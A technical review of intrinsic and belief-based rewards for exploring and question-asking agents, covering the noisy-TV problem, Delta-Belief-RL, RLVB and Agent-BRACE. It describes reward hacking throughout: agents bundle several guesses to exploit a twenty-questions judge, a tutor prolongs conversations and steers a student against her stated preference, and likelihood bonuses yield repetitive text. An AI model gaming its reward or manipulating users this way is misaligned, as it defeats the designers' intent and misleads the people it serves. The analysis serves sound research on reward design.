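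*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) replaces the second term with an estimate of the error that will remain after training. A small network, the critic, learns this noise floor from the errors left after each update. Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells show a fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels, and the other half show a new random pattern on every visit. The reference signal, which no agent receives as a reward, is the world model's average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps.

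| Exploration bonus | Final error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND on the pixel patterns | 6.84 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error minus learned noise floor | 1.86 |
| Error minus true noise floor | 1.74 |

A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel has an error of √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07, so the raw-error agent's final model was no better than that constant guess on the cells it could have learned. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that random movement is a strong baseline in an open grid, and they have not yet tested the critic in a visually complex environment.

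*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) tested a related learning-progress reward on more tasks. In one, the agent drives a car in a valley and can take an extra action that replaces its observation with noise. Adding the noise reduced the share of states the learning-progress agent visited from 76.5% to 67.0%. For a bonus based on disagreement among several models, the share fell from 91.2% to 61.0%, and for one based on action-predicting features, from 90.9% to 12.8%. The learning-progress agent lost the least, but it also explored less than the other two when there was no noise.

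*BAMDP Shaping* suggests a different change to the formula, basing the reward on the change in prediction error instead of its level. Turning towards the TV raises the error and earns a reward, while turning away lowers it and brings a penalty of about the same size. Continuing to watch earns roughly nothing. Apart from discounting, the rewards and penalties along any path add up to the difference in prediction error between its start and its end.

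### Rewards for changed beliefs

An agent gets no reward from noise if it keeps an exact posterior over the possible worlds and earns reward only when that posterior changes. Static from a TV has the same probability in every possible world, so Bayes' rule multiplies every world's probability by the same factor, and rescaling leaves the posterior unchanged. The software demonstration *AIXIjs* (2017) places a source of noise next to the agent's starting square. Agents that seek surprise stay and watch it, while an agent that maximises information gain explores normally. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, had already shown that an information-gain agent doesn't treat noise as information. Computing the posterior takes a lot of computation, which, as Hou and colleagues note, makes such methods hard to scale to visual environments.

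There are several ways to turn a change of belief into a number. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, compare four. Write q for a world's probability before an observation and p for its probability afterwards, and sum over all possible worlds:

- information: Σ p log₂(p/q)
- Brier gain: Σ (p − q)²
- Hellinger: Σ (√p − √q)²
- absolute change: Σ |p − q|

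The Hellinger and absolute rewards come from Orseau and colleagues. Both omit the factor of ½ that many definitions of these distances put in front.

### The sixteen-world example

Suppose four fair coin flips, hidden from the agent, determine which of sixteen equally likely worlds it is in. The agent's first action commits it to one of two options. FULL reveals all four flips at once. PARTIAL reveals the first three flips, one per step, and never the fourth.

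Under FULL, the true world's probability rises from 1/16 to 1, and each of the other fifteen probabilities falls from 1/16 to 0. The total absolute change is 15/16 + 15 × 1/16 = 15/8, or 1.875.

Under PARTIAL, each bit eliminates half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the rest. The eliminated worlds lose a total probability of ½ and the survivors gain ½, so each bit earns 1. Three bits earn 3, which means the agent gets 60% more reward for learning less. Multiplying the rewards by ½ would change the totals to 0.9375 and 1.5 but leave their order the same.

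The other rewards follow from the same probabilities.

| Reward | FULL | PARTIAL | Option with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (bits) | 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | FULL |
| Brier gain | 15/16 ≈ 0.94 | 1/16 + 1/8 + 1/4 ≈ 0.44 | FULL |
| Hellinger | 3/2 = 1.50 | 3 × (2 − √2) ≈ 1.76 | PARTIAL |
| Absolute change | 15/8 ≈ 1.88 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | PARTIAL |

Information and Brier gain rank the options correctly because their expected totals depend only on the agent's initial and final beliefs. The expected information reward equals the expected fall in entropy. Entropy starts at 4 bits and ends at 0 under FULL and 1 under PARTIAL, so the totals are 4 and 3 however many steps the agent takes. Expected Brier gain equals the expected rise in the sum of squared probabilities, which starts at 1/16 and ends at 1 under FULL and ½ under PARTIAL. In both cases, the intermediate values cancel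 when the rewards are added, much as they do when an agent earns reward for changes in prediction error.

A reward for absolute change instead measures the total length of the belief's path. Revealing all four bits one at a time would earn 4, more than twice the reward for revealing them together, though the agent would end up knowing the same thing. A single update can never earn more than 2, and revealing any finite number of fair bits at once earns less than 2. Without discounting, the agent therefore earns more from two bits revealed in sequence, which earn 2.

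Discounting helps only if it is fairly steep. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, PARTIAL earns 1 + γ + γ² in absolute change, which exceeds 1.875 once γ is above about 0.56. For the Hellinger reward, the threshold is about 0.85. Viteri and colleagues state their result for γ ≥ 0.9, where both rewards favour PARTIAL.

The failure here comes entirely from the formula that converts beliefs into reward. The agent's posterior is exact, there is no noise, and no learned model makes an error. Even a correct estimate of the agent's own uncertainty therefore doesn't make it safe to reward every change in that estimate. The same applies to rewards for belief change in language models, whose beliefs are also rarely exact. This matters because the cancellation in the information and Brier rewards relies on the posterior being right on average, which Bayes' rule guarantees but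 a learned estimate may not satisfy.

Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their learning-progress reward is at least a constant multiple of information gain and is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing. These properties rule out rewarding pure noise, but they don't guarantee that the more informative of two options gets the higher reward. A reward for absolute change in belief is also zero exactly when the belief stays the same, yet in the example it is higher for PARTIAL, the less informative option.

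### Where belief rewards choose well

Viteri and colleagues compare exploration policies without relying on any of these rewards. They ask whether the record from one policy is enough to reproduce the observations another policy would have made. A FULL record is enough to reproduce PARTIAL's observations, but someone with only a PARTIAL record would have to guess the fourth bit, with a 50% chance of being right. FULL is therefore strictly better, whatever the agent later uses the evidence for.

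They apply the same test to a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off. Or it can play with the display, which shows random colours with known probabilities. In either case, the agent would hear the alarm if it rang. Inspection is strictly better by the reproduction test, because no finite period of silence can rule out a later alarm.

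A surprisal reward leads the agent to the wrong choice even when its forecasts are exact. The agent receives an average of 2 bits from the startup observation under both choices. After that, it receives another bit each time the active display updates, and nothing from the dark one, so every policy that maximises discounted surprisal skips the inspection. This is the noisy TV problem without a learning algorithm or its errors.

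An agent maximizing any of the four belief rewards chooses the inspection at every discount factor below 1. Absolute change gives a reward of 1 for the startup answer, while the extra belief changes available later to an agent that skipped it add up to at most 0.75. This formula fails in the sixteen-world example but works here because it assigns less reward to the staged evidence than to the immediate answer.

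Without discounting, Hellinger and absolute change still favour inspection, but information gain and Brier gain give every policy the same total, 2 bits and 2/3 respectively. An agent that only listens becomes nearly certain, after a long silence, that the alarm will never ring. Its average uncertainty therefore shrinks to zero in the limit, and its total equals the inspecting agent's even though the inspecting agent had the answer from the start.

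This tie requires infinitely many possible worlds. Viteri and colleagues prove that if the number of worlds is finite and each has a positive starting probability, a policy that gathers strictly better evidence always has higher undiscounted information and Brier totals. With discounting, an agent may still prefer a little evidence now to more evidence later. And in many choices, no option gives strictly better evidence than the others, for example when an agent can read only one of two unrelated bits. The reward then determines which bit the agent learns, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is the one the designer needs.

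These results describe policies that maximise each reward exactly. A training algorithm might not find those policies, though in the sixteen-world example an agent can discover PARTIAL by chance with a single action.

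## Rewarding an agent for growing confidence in the right answer

An agent that has to ask questions before it can answer usually learns from a single reward at the end. In twenty questions, that reward depends on whether the agent found the hidden word, and standard training then reinforces every question in a winning game equally, including the useless ones. Rewarding each change in the agent's belief could separate the useful questions from the useless ones. Language models rarely have an exact posterior like the one in the sixteen-world example, but a training program that knows the hidden word can measure the probability the agent assigns to that word before and after each question.

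### The reward in twenty questions

*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) calls this method Delta-Belief-RL. The agents are Qwen3 language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model knows the word, answers the agent's questions with yes or no, and ends the game when a question names the word. The agent has 20 turns.

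After each turn, the program adds the words "Is the secret" to the record of the game, h, and computes the probability that the agent would continue with the hidden word y:

b_t = p(y | h_t, "Is the secret").

The belief change is the difference between successive logarithms,

ΔBelief_t = log b_t − log b_{t−1}.

A question whose answer quadruples the word's probability therefore scores log 4 ≈ 1.39, whether the probability rose from 0.02 to 0.08 or from two in a million to eight in a million. The full reward for a turn is

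r_t = outcome + λ · max(ΔBelief_t, 0) − penalties.

Every turn receives an outcome reward of 2 points if the agent wins the game and 0 if it loses. The penalties are 0.05 per turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. The belief term can't go below zero, so a turn that lowers the agent's belief in the correct word adds no further penalty. Training uses groups of 16 games and compares the reward at each turn with the group's average at the same turn.

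Before training on the signal, Auzina and colleagues tested it by having the Qwen3 models read games played by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The Qwen3 models' belief in the hidden word rose over the turns, and rose more in games that ended in a win. The researchers then had the agent draft eight questions at every turn, simulated the answer to each, and kept the question that produced the largest change in belief. Success rates rose at every model size they tried.

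These checks show that the signal tracks progress on questions the agent already tends to ask. They test the signal under only weak optimization, since picking the best of eight questions shifts the policy by at most about 1.2 nats per turn, according to the best-of-n formula.

### What training achieved

The comparison method trains on the outcome and the penalties but not the belief term, and it gives every turn of a game the same credit. Both methods start from a model already trained to imitate successful games.

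| Agent | After imitation | Outcome-only training | With the belief reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

The figures are success rates on words the agents never saw in training, though other tables in the paper list the last figure as 35.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 670 billion parameters, won 14.4% of the games.

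An agent wins only by naming the word, so it can't raise its success rate merely by becoming more confident. But the judge accepted any question that contained the word, and the agent learned to pack several guesses into one, as in "Is the fruit a honeycrisp apple, or a McIntosh apple, or a cider apple?" Auzina and colleagues call this the optimal policy for their environment, and that's fair, though it fits the game's rules better than its intent. The tactic came from the outcome check, which the comparison agents also trained on, so it makes the absolute success rates harder to interpret than the differences between methods.

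The transfer tests are better evidence that the agents learned to look for information. The researchers gave the agents trained on twenty questions other tasks, with no belief reward or further training. At 4 billion parameters, the belief-trained agent beat the outcome-trained one by 12.6 percentage points at guessing a person's home city, 11.1 at diagnosing a customer's problem and 28.5 at solving murder mysteries. The city task had automatic checks against bundled questions and multiple guesses. The murder mystery figure is the least precise because there were only 50 mysteries, with at most five suspects each. When the researchers extended twenty questions to 50 turns, the belief-trained 4-billion-parameter agent's lead grew to 26 points.

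A weight (λ) of 0.1 on the belief term worked best, 0.05 also trained stably, and training collapsed at 0.5 or more. Raw belief changes ranged from about −22 to 24, so at λ = 0.5 the agent could earn about 12 points in a single turn, six times the reward for winning. The agent may have learned to increase its belief at the expense of winning, or the updates may have become too large and erratic. A rising belief reward alongside falling success would support the first explanation, but Auzina and colleagues report only the collapse.

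Auzina and colleagues also tried to reduce overoptimisation with a lagged reference policy, a copy of the agent whose weights trail behind the agent's own. Both this version and the raw, unclipped belief change trained noticeably worse than the clipped reward. They attribute this to large and often negative rewards, which outweighed the outcome reward in both variants. That explanation has little to do with overoptimisation, so a lagged reference with clipping might do better. A KL penalty made no noticeable difference, and they left it out.

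### Detours and the clipped reward

Clipping made training more stable, but it also removed a useful property of the belief reward. Without it, the intermediate beliefs cancel, much as they do under the information and Brier rewards, and the belief rewards of a whole game add up to a single difference:

Σ ΔBelief_t = log b_N − log b_0.

An agent that gets confused and recovers earns the same total as one that went straight to the same final belief. Detours pay nothing.

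This is an instance of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. A designer picks any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor. The additions cancel along any path, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of addition may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

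In Delta-Belief-RL the potential would be log b, with γ = 1. The cancellation leaves the best policy unchanged only if the potential has the same value wherever a game ends. Log b varies between endings, so even the unclipped reward would favor finishing with a high belief in the right answer, which is at least the direction the designers want.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a tutor to find out how a simulated student likes to learn. A separate, frozen model estimated the probability of each learning style from the conversation. When the tutor's reward at every turn was the current probability of the true style, it learned to prolong conversations. Rewarding the change in log-probability instead, so that gains and later losses cancel, prevented this, and a judge model chose the resulting conversations 81% of the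 time.

The clipped reward has a similar weakness on paper. Suppose the agent's belief in the hidden word goes 0.02, 0.08, 0.02, 0.08. Each rise earns log 4, for a total of 2.77, while the net gain is only 1.39. In general,

Σ max(ΔBelief_t, 0) = (log b_N − log b_0) + (sum of all falls in log-belief),

so every loss of confidence that the agent later makes good adds its full size to the total. The only limit is the length of the game.

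This analysis is based on the formula, and Auzina and colleagues report no agent that behaved this way. As training went on, their agents asked fewer questions per game and repeated themselves less. Both numbers fell faster than under outcome-only training, whereas cycling would more likely raise them.

Other parts of the reward also discourage such detours. At λ = 0.1, the detour in the example earns an extra 0.14, but its two extra turns incur a penalty of 0.10, leaving a net gain of 0.04. A two-turn detour still gives a net gain whenever it swings the belief by more than a factor of about 2.7. The outcome reward is a stronger deterrent because an agent that wastes turns risks losing 2 points, but it has less effect in games that the agent would win or lose anyway.

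Training also rewards each question only for the belief change that directly follows it, which probably helps. A question that confuses the agent gets a belief reward of zero and no credit for the later recovery, so training should do little to reinforce such questions. But rewarding questions this way means the guarantee from potential-based shaping wouldn't apply even without clipping, because the theorem concerns total rewards over a whole game and this training method never adds them up.

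With an exact posterior and truthful answers, each answer would rule out only wrong words, so the probability of the hidden word would never fall and there would be no decreases to clip. The decreases come from mistaken answers and from the model's own faulty updating. Where a simulator can compute the exact posterior, that posterior can supply the training signal instead, as in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) and *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026).

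### What the known answer guarantees

Delta-Belief-RL rewards an agent only for growing more confident in the right answer. A reward for certainty in general could also reward growing confidence in a wrong one. Suppose an agent gives 50% probability to the right answer and 50% to a wrong one, then reads a misleading document and shifts to 10% and 90%. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so a reward for reduced uncertainty would be +0.53. The log-probability of the right answer falls by 2.3 bits, so a reward based on that would penalise the same step.

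Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, changed their reward for this reason. Their theory defines information gain as a fall in entropy, but they train search agents on how much the retrieved documents raise the log-probability of the correct answer. To estimate these probabilities, they sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and add up the probability in the correct group. Wan and colleagues trained a tutor on entropy, and it showed what they call "controlling behavior". It steered conversations so that the frozen model became confident in one learning style, and in one example it pushed hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories.

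The reward depends on the agent's belief in the known answer, but that belief is computed from the agent's own weights, which training changes. An update that doubles the word's probability at every point in the game does no harm, because the ratio b_t/b_{t−1} stays the same, and so does the reward. But a change in how strongly the agent reacts to evidence does affect the reward. If one agent moves from 0.02 to 0.16 after an answer and another moves from 0.02 to 0.08 after the same answer, the first earns 50% more, even though its question was no better.

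An agent may also be able to raise its measured belief more subtly, through the wording of its questions. The record h includes the agent's questions as well as the answers, and a language model tends to give more probability to words related to those it has just read. A question that lists several kinds of apple could raise the probability of "honeycrisp" before any answer arrives. Nobody has reported this in Delta-Belief-RL, and the gains on unseen words and other tasks suggest that it wasn't mainly what the agents learned. Reading the belief from a frozen model, as Wan and colleagues do, would stop training from strengthening the effect of wording but wouldn't remove it.

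Likelihood is much easier to exploit as a reward when there is no known answer. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), a bonus for responses with high likelihood under the starting model raised their average log-likelihood from −1.50 to −0.68. Their rated quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 as they became long and repetitive.

### Likelihood rewards for search and reasoning

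Several other methods score an agent by the likelihood of a known answer. They differ mainly in when they measure this likelihood and how they handle a drop in it. *A²TGPO* (2026) rewards each turn of a tool-using agent for the change in the answer's probability. *TreeHCA* (2026) uses the change in the answer's average log-probability per token and keeps the negative scores that Delta-Belief-RL discards. When a turn lowers this value, TreeHCA returns to the point just before that turn and collects alternatives.

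For single-turn reasoning, the model's confidence is measured only once. In *GeneralThinker* (2026), the model writes its reasoning and an answer, and the program replaces that answer with the correct one. The reward is the log-probability the model assigns to the correct answer after that reasoning. Reasoning that leads towards the right answer should make that answer more probable.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards of this kind on mathematics problems with short answers and on tasks with long ones, such as written proofs. Rewards based on the plain probability of the reference answer worked for short answers but failed for long ones, because the probability of a long answer stays close to zero even as the model improves. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.8, the whole answer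 has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Raising every token to 0.85 increases that only to about 9 in 100 million, but it raises the log-probability by about 6. Of the rewards tested, only those based on log-probability did well in every setting, and on the mathematics problems they matched or beat rewards based on whether the answer was correct.

On the long-answer tasks, though, the reward rose even though the models did little of the reasoning it was meant to train. Under log-probability rewards, the models' written reasoning became shorter early in training. On mathematics it later recovered, but on long answers it stayed very short, and the models performed about as well as models trained to predict the answer directly with no reasoning. The gradient of the reward has two parts, which may explain this. One makes helpful reasoning more common, and the other makes the reference answer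 more probable after whatever reasoning came before. The second part is ordinary imitation, and it can raise the reward on its own. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried KL penalties and length bonuses, which preserved the reasoning but made performance worse. So reasoning may have been of little use on these tasks, and dropping it may have been the right result. Either way, a rising likelihood of the answer is weak evidence of better reasoning.

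Delta-Belief-RL, as Auzina and colleagues describe it, has no such imitation term. It treats the belief change as a fixed number attached to the agent's question, so an update doesn't directly raise the probability the agent assigns to the hidden word. Training could inflate that probability only as a side effect of teaching the agent to ask different questions.

### Agents that stop asking

Training on outcomes alone avoids these problems with measured belief, but it can fail to teach an agent to gather evidence. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks such as questioning a simulated patient and choosing a diagnosis. The agents' rewards rose, but the number of new clinical facts they obtained per question stayed flat or fell.

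To test how much the patient's answers mattered, the researchers replaced them all with "Unknown". An untrained model's score fell from 41.25 to 30.50. A trained model's score fell only from 61.00 to 55.50, so it kept most of its gain without any information from the patient. It also changed its beliefs less, with a measure of belief consistency rising from 78.7 to 92.8. Some of this may be legitimate, since a trained model can learn to read the opening case description better, but the reward gave it no incentive to ask better questions as well.

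Zou and colleagues call the condition information self-locking. They trace it to two skills that depend on each other, choosing informative questions and updating on the answers. An agent gets no reward for a good question if it ignores the reply, and an agent that asks poor questions gets little practice at updating. In one experiment, they kept the questions fixed but had a stronger model or a hand-written rule do the updating, and the final reward then correlated much more strongly with how informative the questions were.

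The paper also proves a bound on how fast training can improve an agent that is poor at both asking informative questions and updating its beliefs. Let I be the amount a perfect Bayesian would learn from the agent's questions, and C the total of all rises in the agent's own belief in the truth. When both are small, and under many assumptions, one training step of size η can raise I by at most about ηαC and C by at most about η(β₁I + β₂C), where α, β₁ and β₂ are constants of the task. If both skills start near zero, both improve slowly. C ignores falls in belief, as the clipped reward does, so an agent whose belief swings back and forth would count as good at updating.

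Belief rewards address only part of this problem. They can give credit at every turn, but if an agent asks a good question and doesn't absorb the answer, its belief doesn't change and the question earns no belief reward. Auzina and colleagues found possible evidence of this limit. Training with the belief reward made belief rise clearly faster in their 4-billion-parameter agent but not visibly faster in their 1.7-billion-parameter agent, though the smaller agent did win more games.

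As a remedy, Zou and colleagues score the agent's questions and belief updates separately. A question gets +1 if the reply reveals something new and −1 if it doesn't. A belief update gets +1 if the agent's stated confidence in the right answer rose and −1 if it fell. Training then shifts credit within each conversation from the negative steps to the positive ones, and the shifts sum to zero. Because only the direction of a belief change counts, an agent gains nothing by exaggerating its size.

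The change improved results in 27 of 28 comparisons. On a hard troubleshooting task, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 21.3% with outcome-only training, 36.0% with the question labels, and 42.3% with both kinds. On a task of inferring a user's preferences, the score rose from 18.3 to 80.3. The researchers then flipped labels at random to test how much noise the method tolerates. With half of them flipped, the labels carry no information, so in theory they should not help, yet the preference score still rose to 30.3. Some of the improvement on that task may therefore come from run-to-run variation or from the reweighting itself, although neither is likely to explain a rise to 80.3.

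## Replacing the agent's belief with the exact posterior

Delta-Belief-RL reads beliefs from the same agent that it trains. In a simulated task, the training program can often compute how strongly the evidence supports each possible answer without relying on the agent's own beliefs, because it has access to what each action would reveal under every answer. Sin and colleagues used this idea in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB), a training method meant to stop agents from answering too early. On their training tasks, untrained models gave between 64% and 97% of their answers before the evidence was sufficient.

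### From the rules of a task to a reward

The simulator starts with a list of every possible hidden answer and a prior probability for each, and it computes the posterior without showing it to the agent. In RLVB's training tasks, an observation is either certain or impossible under a given answer, so applying Bayes' rule only requires removing the answers that the evidence contradicts and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

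A program called the teacher uses this posterior to value each possible next action. If b_max is the probability of the most likely answer, stopping now and giving that answer is worth

log(c · φ · b_max).

In most of the tasks, the discount c shrinks by 2% with every step. The factor φ corrects for the agent's mistakes and equals 1 if the agent always names the most probable answer. To value an evidence-gathering action, the teacher finds the best option after each observation the action might produce and averages the values of those options. In the tabletop tasks, the teacher looks two actions ahead.

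The teacher then turns values into probabilities. If Δ is the value of the best answer minus the value of the best evidence-gathering action, the teacher answers with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/τ)).

Sin and colleagues set τ to 0.1, so a small difference in value becomes a large difference in probability. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability the teacher assigns to the agent's action. The reward is close to zero if the teacher would almost certainly have taken that action, and very negative if the teacher would almost never have taken it.

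The training procedure samples about 32 alternative turns at the same point in a game and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Each turn receives only its own reward, because the look-ahead already accounts for what follows. An agent can't get more reward by collecting the same evidence in smaller pieces, as it can under some rewards for moving the posterior.

### Two cups left

In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cup 1, which hid a green cylinder, and cup 3, which was empty. Cups 2 and 4 now each have a ½ probability of hiding the red cylinder.

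With φ at 1 and the discount for steps already taken left out, answering now is worth log ½ ≈ −0.693. Lifting either remaining cup settles the question but takes one more step, so it is worth log 0.98 ≈ −0.020. Δ is therefore −0.673, and the teacher answers with a probability of about 0.0012. It splits this equally between the two cups, so "cup 4" gets about 0.0006. The reward for guessing cup 4 is the logarithm of that probability, about −7.42. The reward for lifting another cup is 0.00 to two decimal places.

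The calculation doesn't use the cylinder's true position, so a lucky guess and an unlucky one both receive −7.42. A reward for the final outcome gives full credit to half of these guesses. A third option is for a judge with access to the hidden answer to score the agent's stated belief by the share of its claims that are true.

| Stated belief | Action | RLVB reward | Outcome reward | Judge's score |
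|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup 2 or cup 4 | Lift cup 2 | 0.00 | Depends on later turns | ½ |
| Cup 2 or cup 4 | Answer cup 4 | −7.42 | 1 or 0 | ½ |
| Cup 4 | Answer cup 4 | −7.42 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |

If the cylinder is under cup 4, the judge gives the unsupported belief twice the score of the correct one. Over many episodes, both beliefs score ½ on average, so the agent gains nothing by reporting its uncertainty accurately.

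### Beliefs scored by a judge

A judge is still useful in tasks where nobody can list all the possible answers. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to train agents for text adventure games, each made up of two language models. The belief model writes a list of claims about the game world and gives each a certainty label, from "confirmed" down to "unknown". The policy model uses that list, the goal and the latest observation to choose an action, without seeing the full history.

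The policy model earns 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The belief model's reward is the average of four scores: how well the list incorporates the latest observation, whether its claims are true, how evenly it uses the seven labels, and whether the agent won. A larger language model assigns the first two scores. A badly formatted list earns zero.

The judge scores the truth of the claims using the true state of the game, without access to the agent's observations. A true claim with a suitable label scores 1, a true claim with a badly chosen label scores ½, and a false claim scores 0 whatever its label. Marking a false claim "doubtful" instead of "confirmed" therefore does not raise this score. The judge's instructions also list "unknown" as a bad label for anything directly observable in the true state, even though the agent may not have been there to observe it.

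The agents nevertheless played well. Singh and colleagues report that, with a 4-billion-parameter model, Agent-BRACE won an average of 79.3% of games across three game types, compared with 74.0% for an agent trained only on outcomes. Without the judge's two scores, the average fell to 75.3%, though the win rate in cooking games rose from 69.0% to 82.0%.

The evidence that the beliefs themselves were accurate is weaker. Over the course of a game, their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, fell from 0.40 to 0.28. Lower is better, but 0.28 is still worse than the 0.25 that always saying 50% would score. The score is poor partly because Singh and colleagues counted "unknown" as a probability of about zero, although 68% of the claims with that label early in a game were true. The judge model that supplied the training reward also decided which claims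 were true in this test.

### What RLVB achieved

Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, on HiddenGames, a set of seven tasks that includes the cups, MineSweeper and a search for a key in a maze of rooms. They tested the models on 756 new games from the same tasks and on two benchmarks not used in training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent moves a small window over a large picture and must decide what the picture shows. RoboQuest has robot tasks in simulated kitchens, such as finding the odd parcel by weighing. It has no exact posterior, so it tests whether the training carries over to tasks where RLVB couldn't be used.

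They also trained a judge-scored agent with a belief reward that closely follows Agent-BRACE's. In their version, a single model sees the full history, states the belief, and acts.

| Agent | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.7% | 17.4% | 34.7% |
| Untrained, stating its belief first | 28.8% | 20.9% | 38.4% |
| Trained to imitate the teacher's winning games | 28.4% | 17.1% | 38.4% |
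| Trained on outcomes, comparing whole episodes | 26.8% | 15.1% | 32.0% |
| Trained with a judge scoring its beliefs | 30.9% | 20.4% | 49.1% |
| RLVB | 38.6% | 30.2% | 59.3% |

The figures are average success rates over the three models. RLVB beat the untrained model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 17.1 percentage points. RLVB agents also state a belief before each action, so the untrained agent that does the same is a fairer comparison. The average gain over that agent is 13.3 points. A second version of RLVB, which used a different training algorithm and also scored the stated beliefs, gained 10.4 points over the untrained model.

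RLVB beat the judge-scored agent in eight of the nine combinations, by 9.3 points on average. For the one model where Sin and colleagues compared training resources, RLVB took 74.2 GPU-hours, while the judge-scored agent took 120.1 and made about 12,600 calls to the judge, which cost only about $10. Much of the difference in GPU-hours probably comes from the second network that the judge-scored agent needs during training, and some comes from RLVB's shorter runs, which ended after 20 to 35 updates, compared with 50 for the judge-scored agent.

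It is hard to say how much of RLVB's lead comes from its exact posterior. The judge scored only beliefs, so the final outcome was the only feedback on the judge-scored agent's decisions to continue or answer. RLVB scored every action directly, compared alternative turns at the same point in a game, and replaced some of the agent's actions in the practice episodes with the teacher's. A judge that scored actions might have closed some of the gap, but the experiments didn't include one.

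Sin and colleagues also use the exact posterior to examine where the gains came from. They count the evidence as sufficient when the most likely answer has a posterior probability of at least 0.95. For RoboQuest, they instead use a checklist of what the agent must have found out. They then split each gain in accuracy into two parts, one from answering with more evidence and one from answering more accurately with the same evidence.

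| | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered with sufficient evidence: untrained | 8% | 0.4% | 36% |
| Answered with sufficient evidence: judge-scored | 20% | 3% | 57% |
| Answered with sufficient evidence: RLVB | 51% | 12% | 74% |
| RLVB's gain from having more evidence (points) | +26.7 | +15.8 | +31.8 |
| RLVB's gain with the same evidence (points) | −8.5 | −2.8 | +0.3 |

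These figures leave out four tasks where the evidence the agent has when it answers can't be measured this way. In the other tasks, all of the improvement came from answering with more evidence.

A simple reminder didn't have the same effect. The test software rejected every agent's first answer and prompted the agent to check whether the evidence really identified it. This raised the untrained models' accuracy on RoboQuest by 6 to 11 points, but changed it by less than 2 points on the other two benchmarks. In the tabletop tasks, the untrained models usually repeated their answer.

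### Better stopping, without better beliefs or better steps

Before each action, the agent writes a line listing the answers it still considers possible. RLVB's reward doesn't score this line, and training didn't make it consistently more accurate. In HiddenGames, one model's line matched the exact set of remaining answers on 60.3% of turns, up from 47.8%, mostly because it wrote fewer unreadable lines. The other two models became less accurate, and in Pro-Worlds accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points for all three. When Sin and colleagues compared agents in the same situations, the trained ones settled prematurely on a single answer less often. But the trained agents also continued into later, harder situations that untrained agents rarely reached.

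The trained agents didn't choose more informative steps either. In HiddenGames, they picked one of the teacher's best actions in 40% of situations, and the untrained agents did so in 37%. In Pro-Worlds, the figures were 53% and 52%. This is partly because a wasted step only delays the best plan by one turn, which lowers the reward by about 0.2, while a premature guess about the cups lowers it by 7.42. So the agent mostly learns from the reward when to answer.

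The main change was that agents began to act on their stated uncertainty. When the evidence was insufficient and their line still listed several answers, untrained agents answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, while trained agents did so 0.1% to 2.2% of the time.

Waiting longer helps only if the extra steps give the agent new information. RLVB's largest gains in HiddenGames were 51 points on a task of matching buttons to lamps and 35 points on the cups task, where every valid step rules out a possibility. RLVB brought no gain in MineSweeper and the maze, where most of the agents' steps revealed very little.

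Sin and colleagues also tried rewarding the belief line for matching the exact posterior. In one model, this raised the share of belief lines that matched in HiddenGames from 39% to 57%, but accuracy there hardly changed, and on RoboQuest it fell from 55.5% to 45.8%. The agent now answered almost every time its line named a single answer, whether the evidence supported that (98% of such turns) or several answers were still possible (95%). When they rewarded only the belief line, accuracy on RoboQuest was 19.7%, below the untrained model's 34.0%.

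### Limits of the exact reward

To compute the posterior, the simulator needs a list of every possible hidden state, a prior, and the probability of each observation. A MineSweeper board with 36 squares and 6 mines has 1,947,792 possible layouts, which a computer can handle. An open-ended task, such as researching a question on the web, has no such list. The teacher's look-ahead requires more computation, which for two steps grows with the square of the number of action–observation pairs. Sin and colleagues want to extend RLVB to tasks where the posterior must be learned, but the reward would then include any errors in the learned posterior.

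One part of the reward, the factor φ, is already an estimate based on the agent's own answers during training. For each number of remaining answers, the program averages how probable the agent's chosen answer was relative to the most probable one. The estimate starts at 1 and changes as the agent answers.

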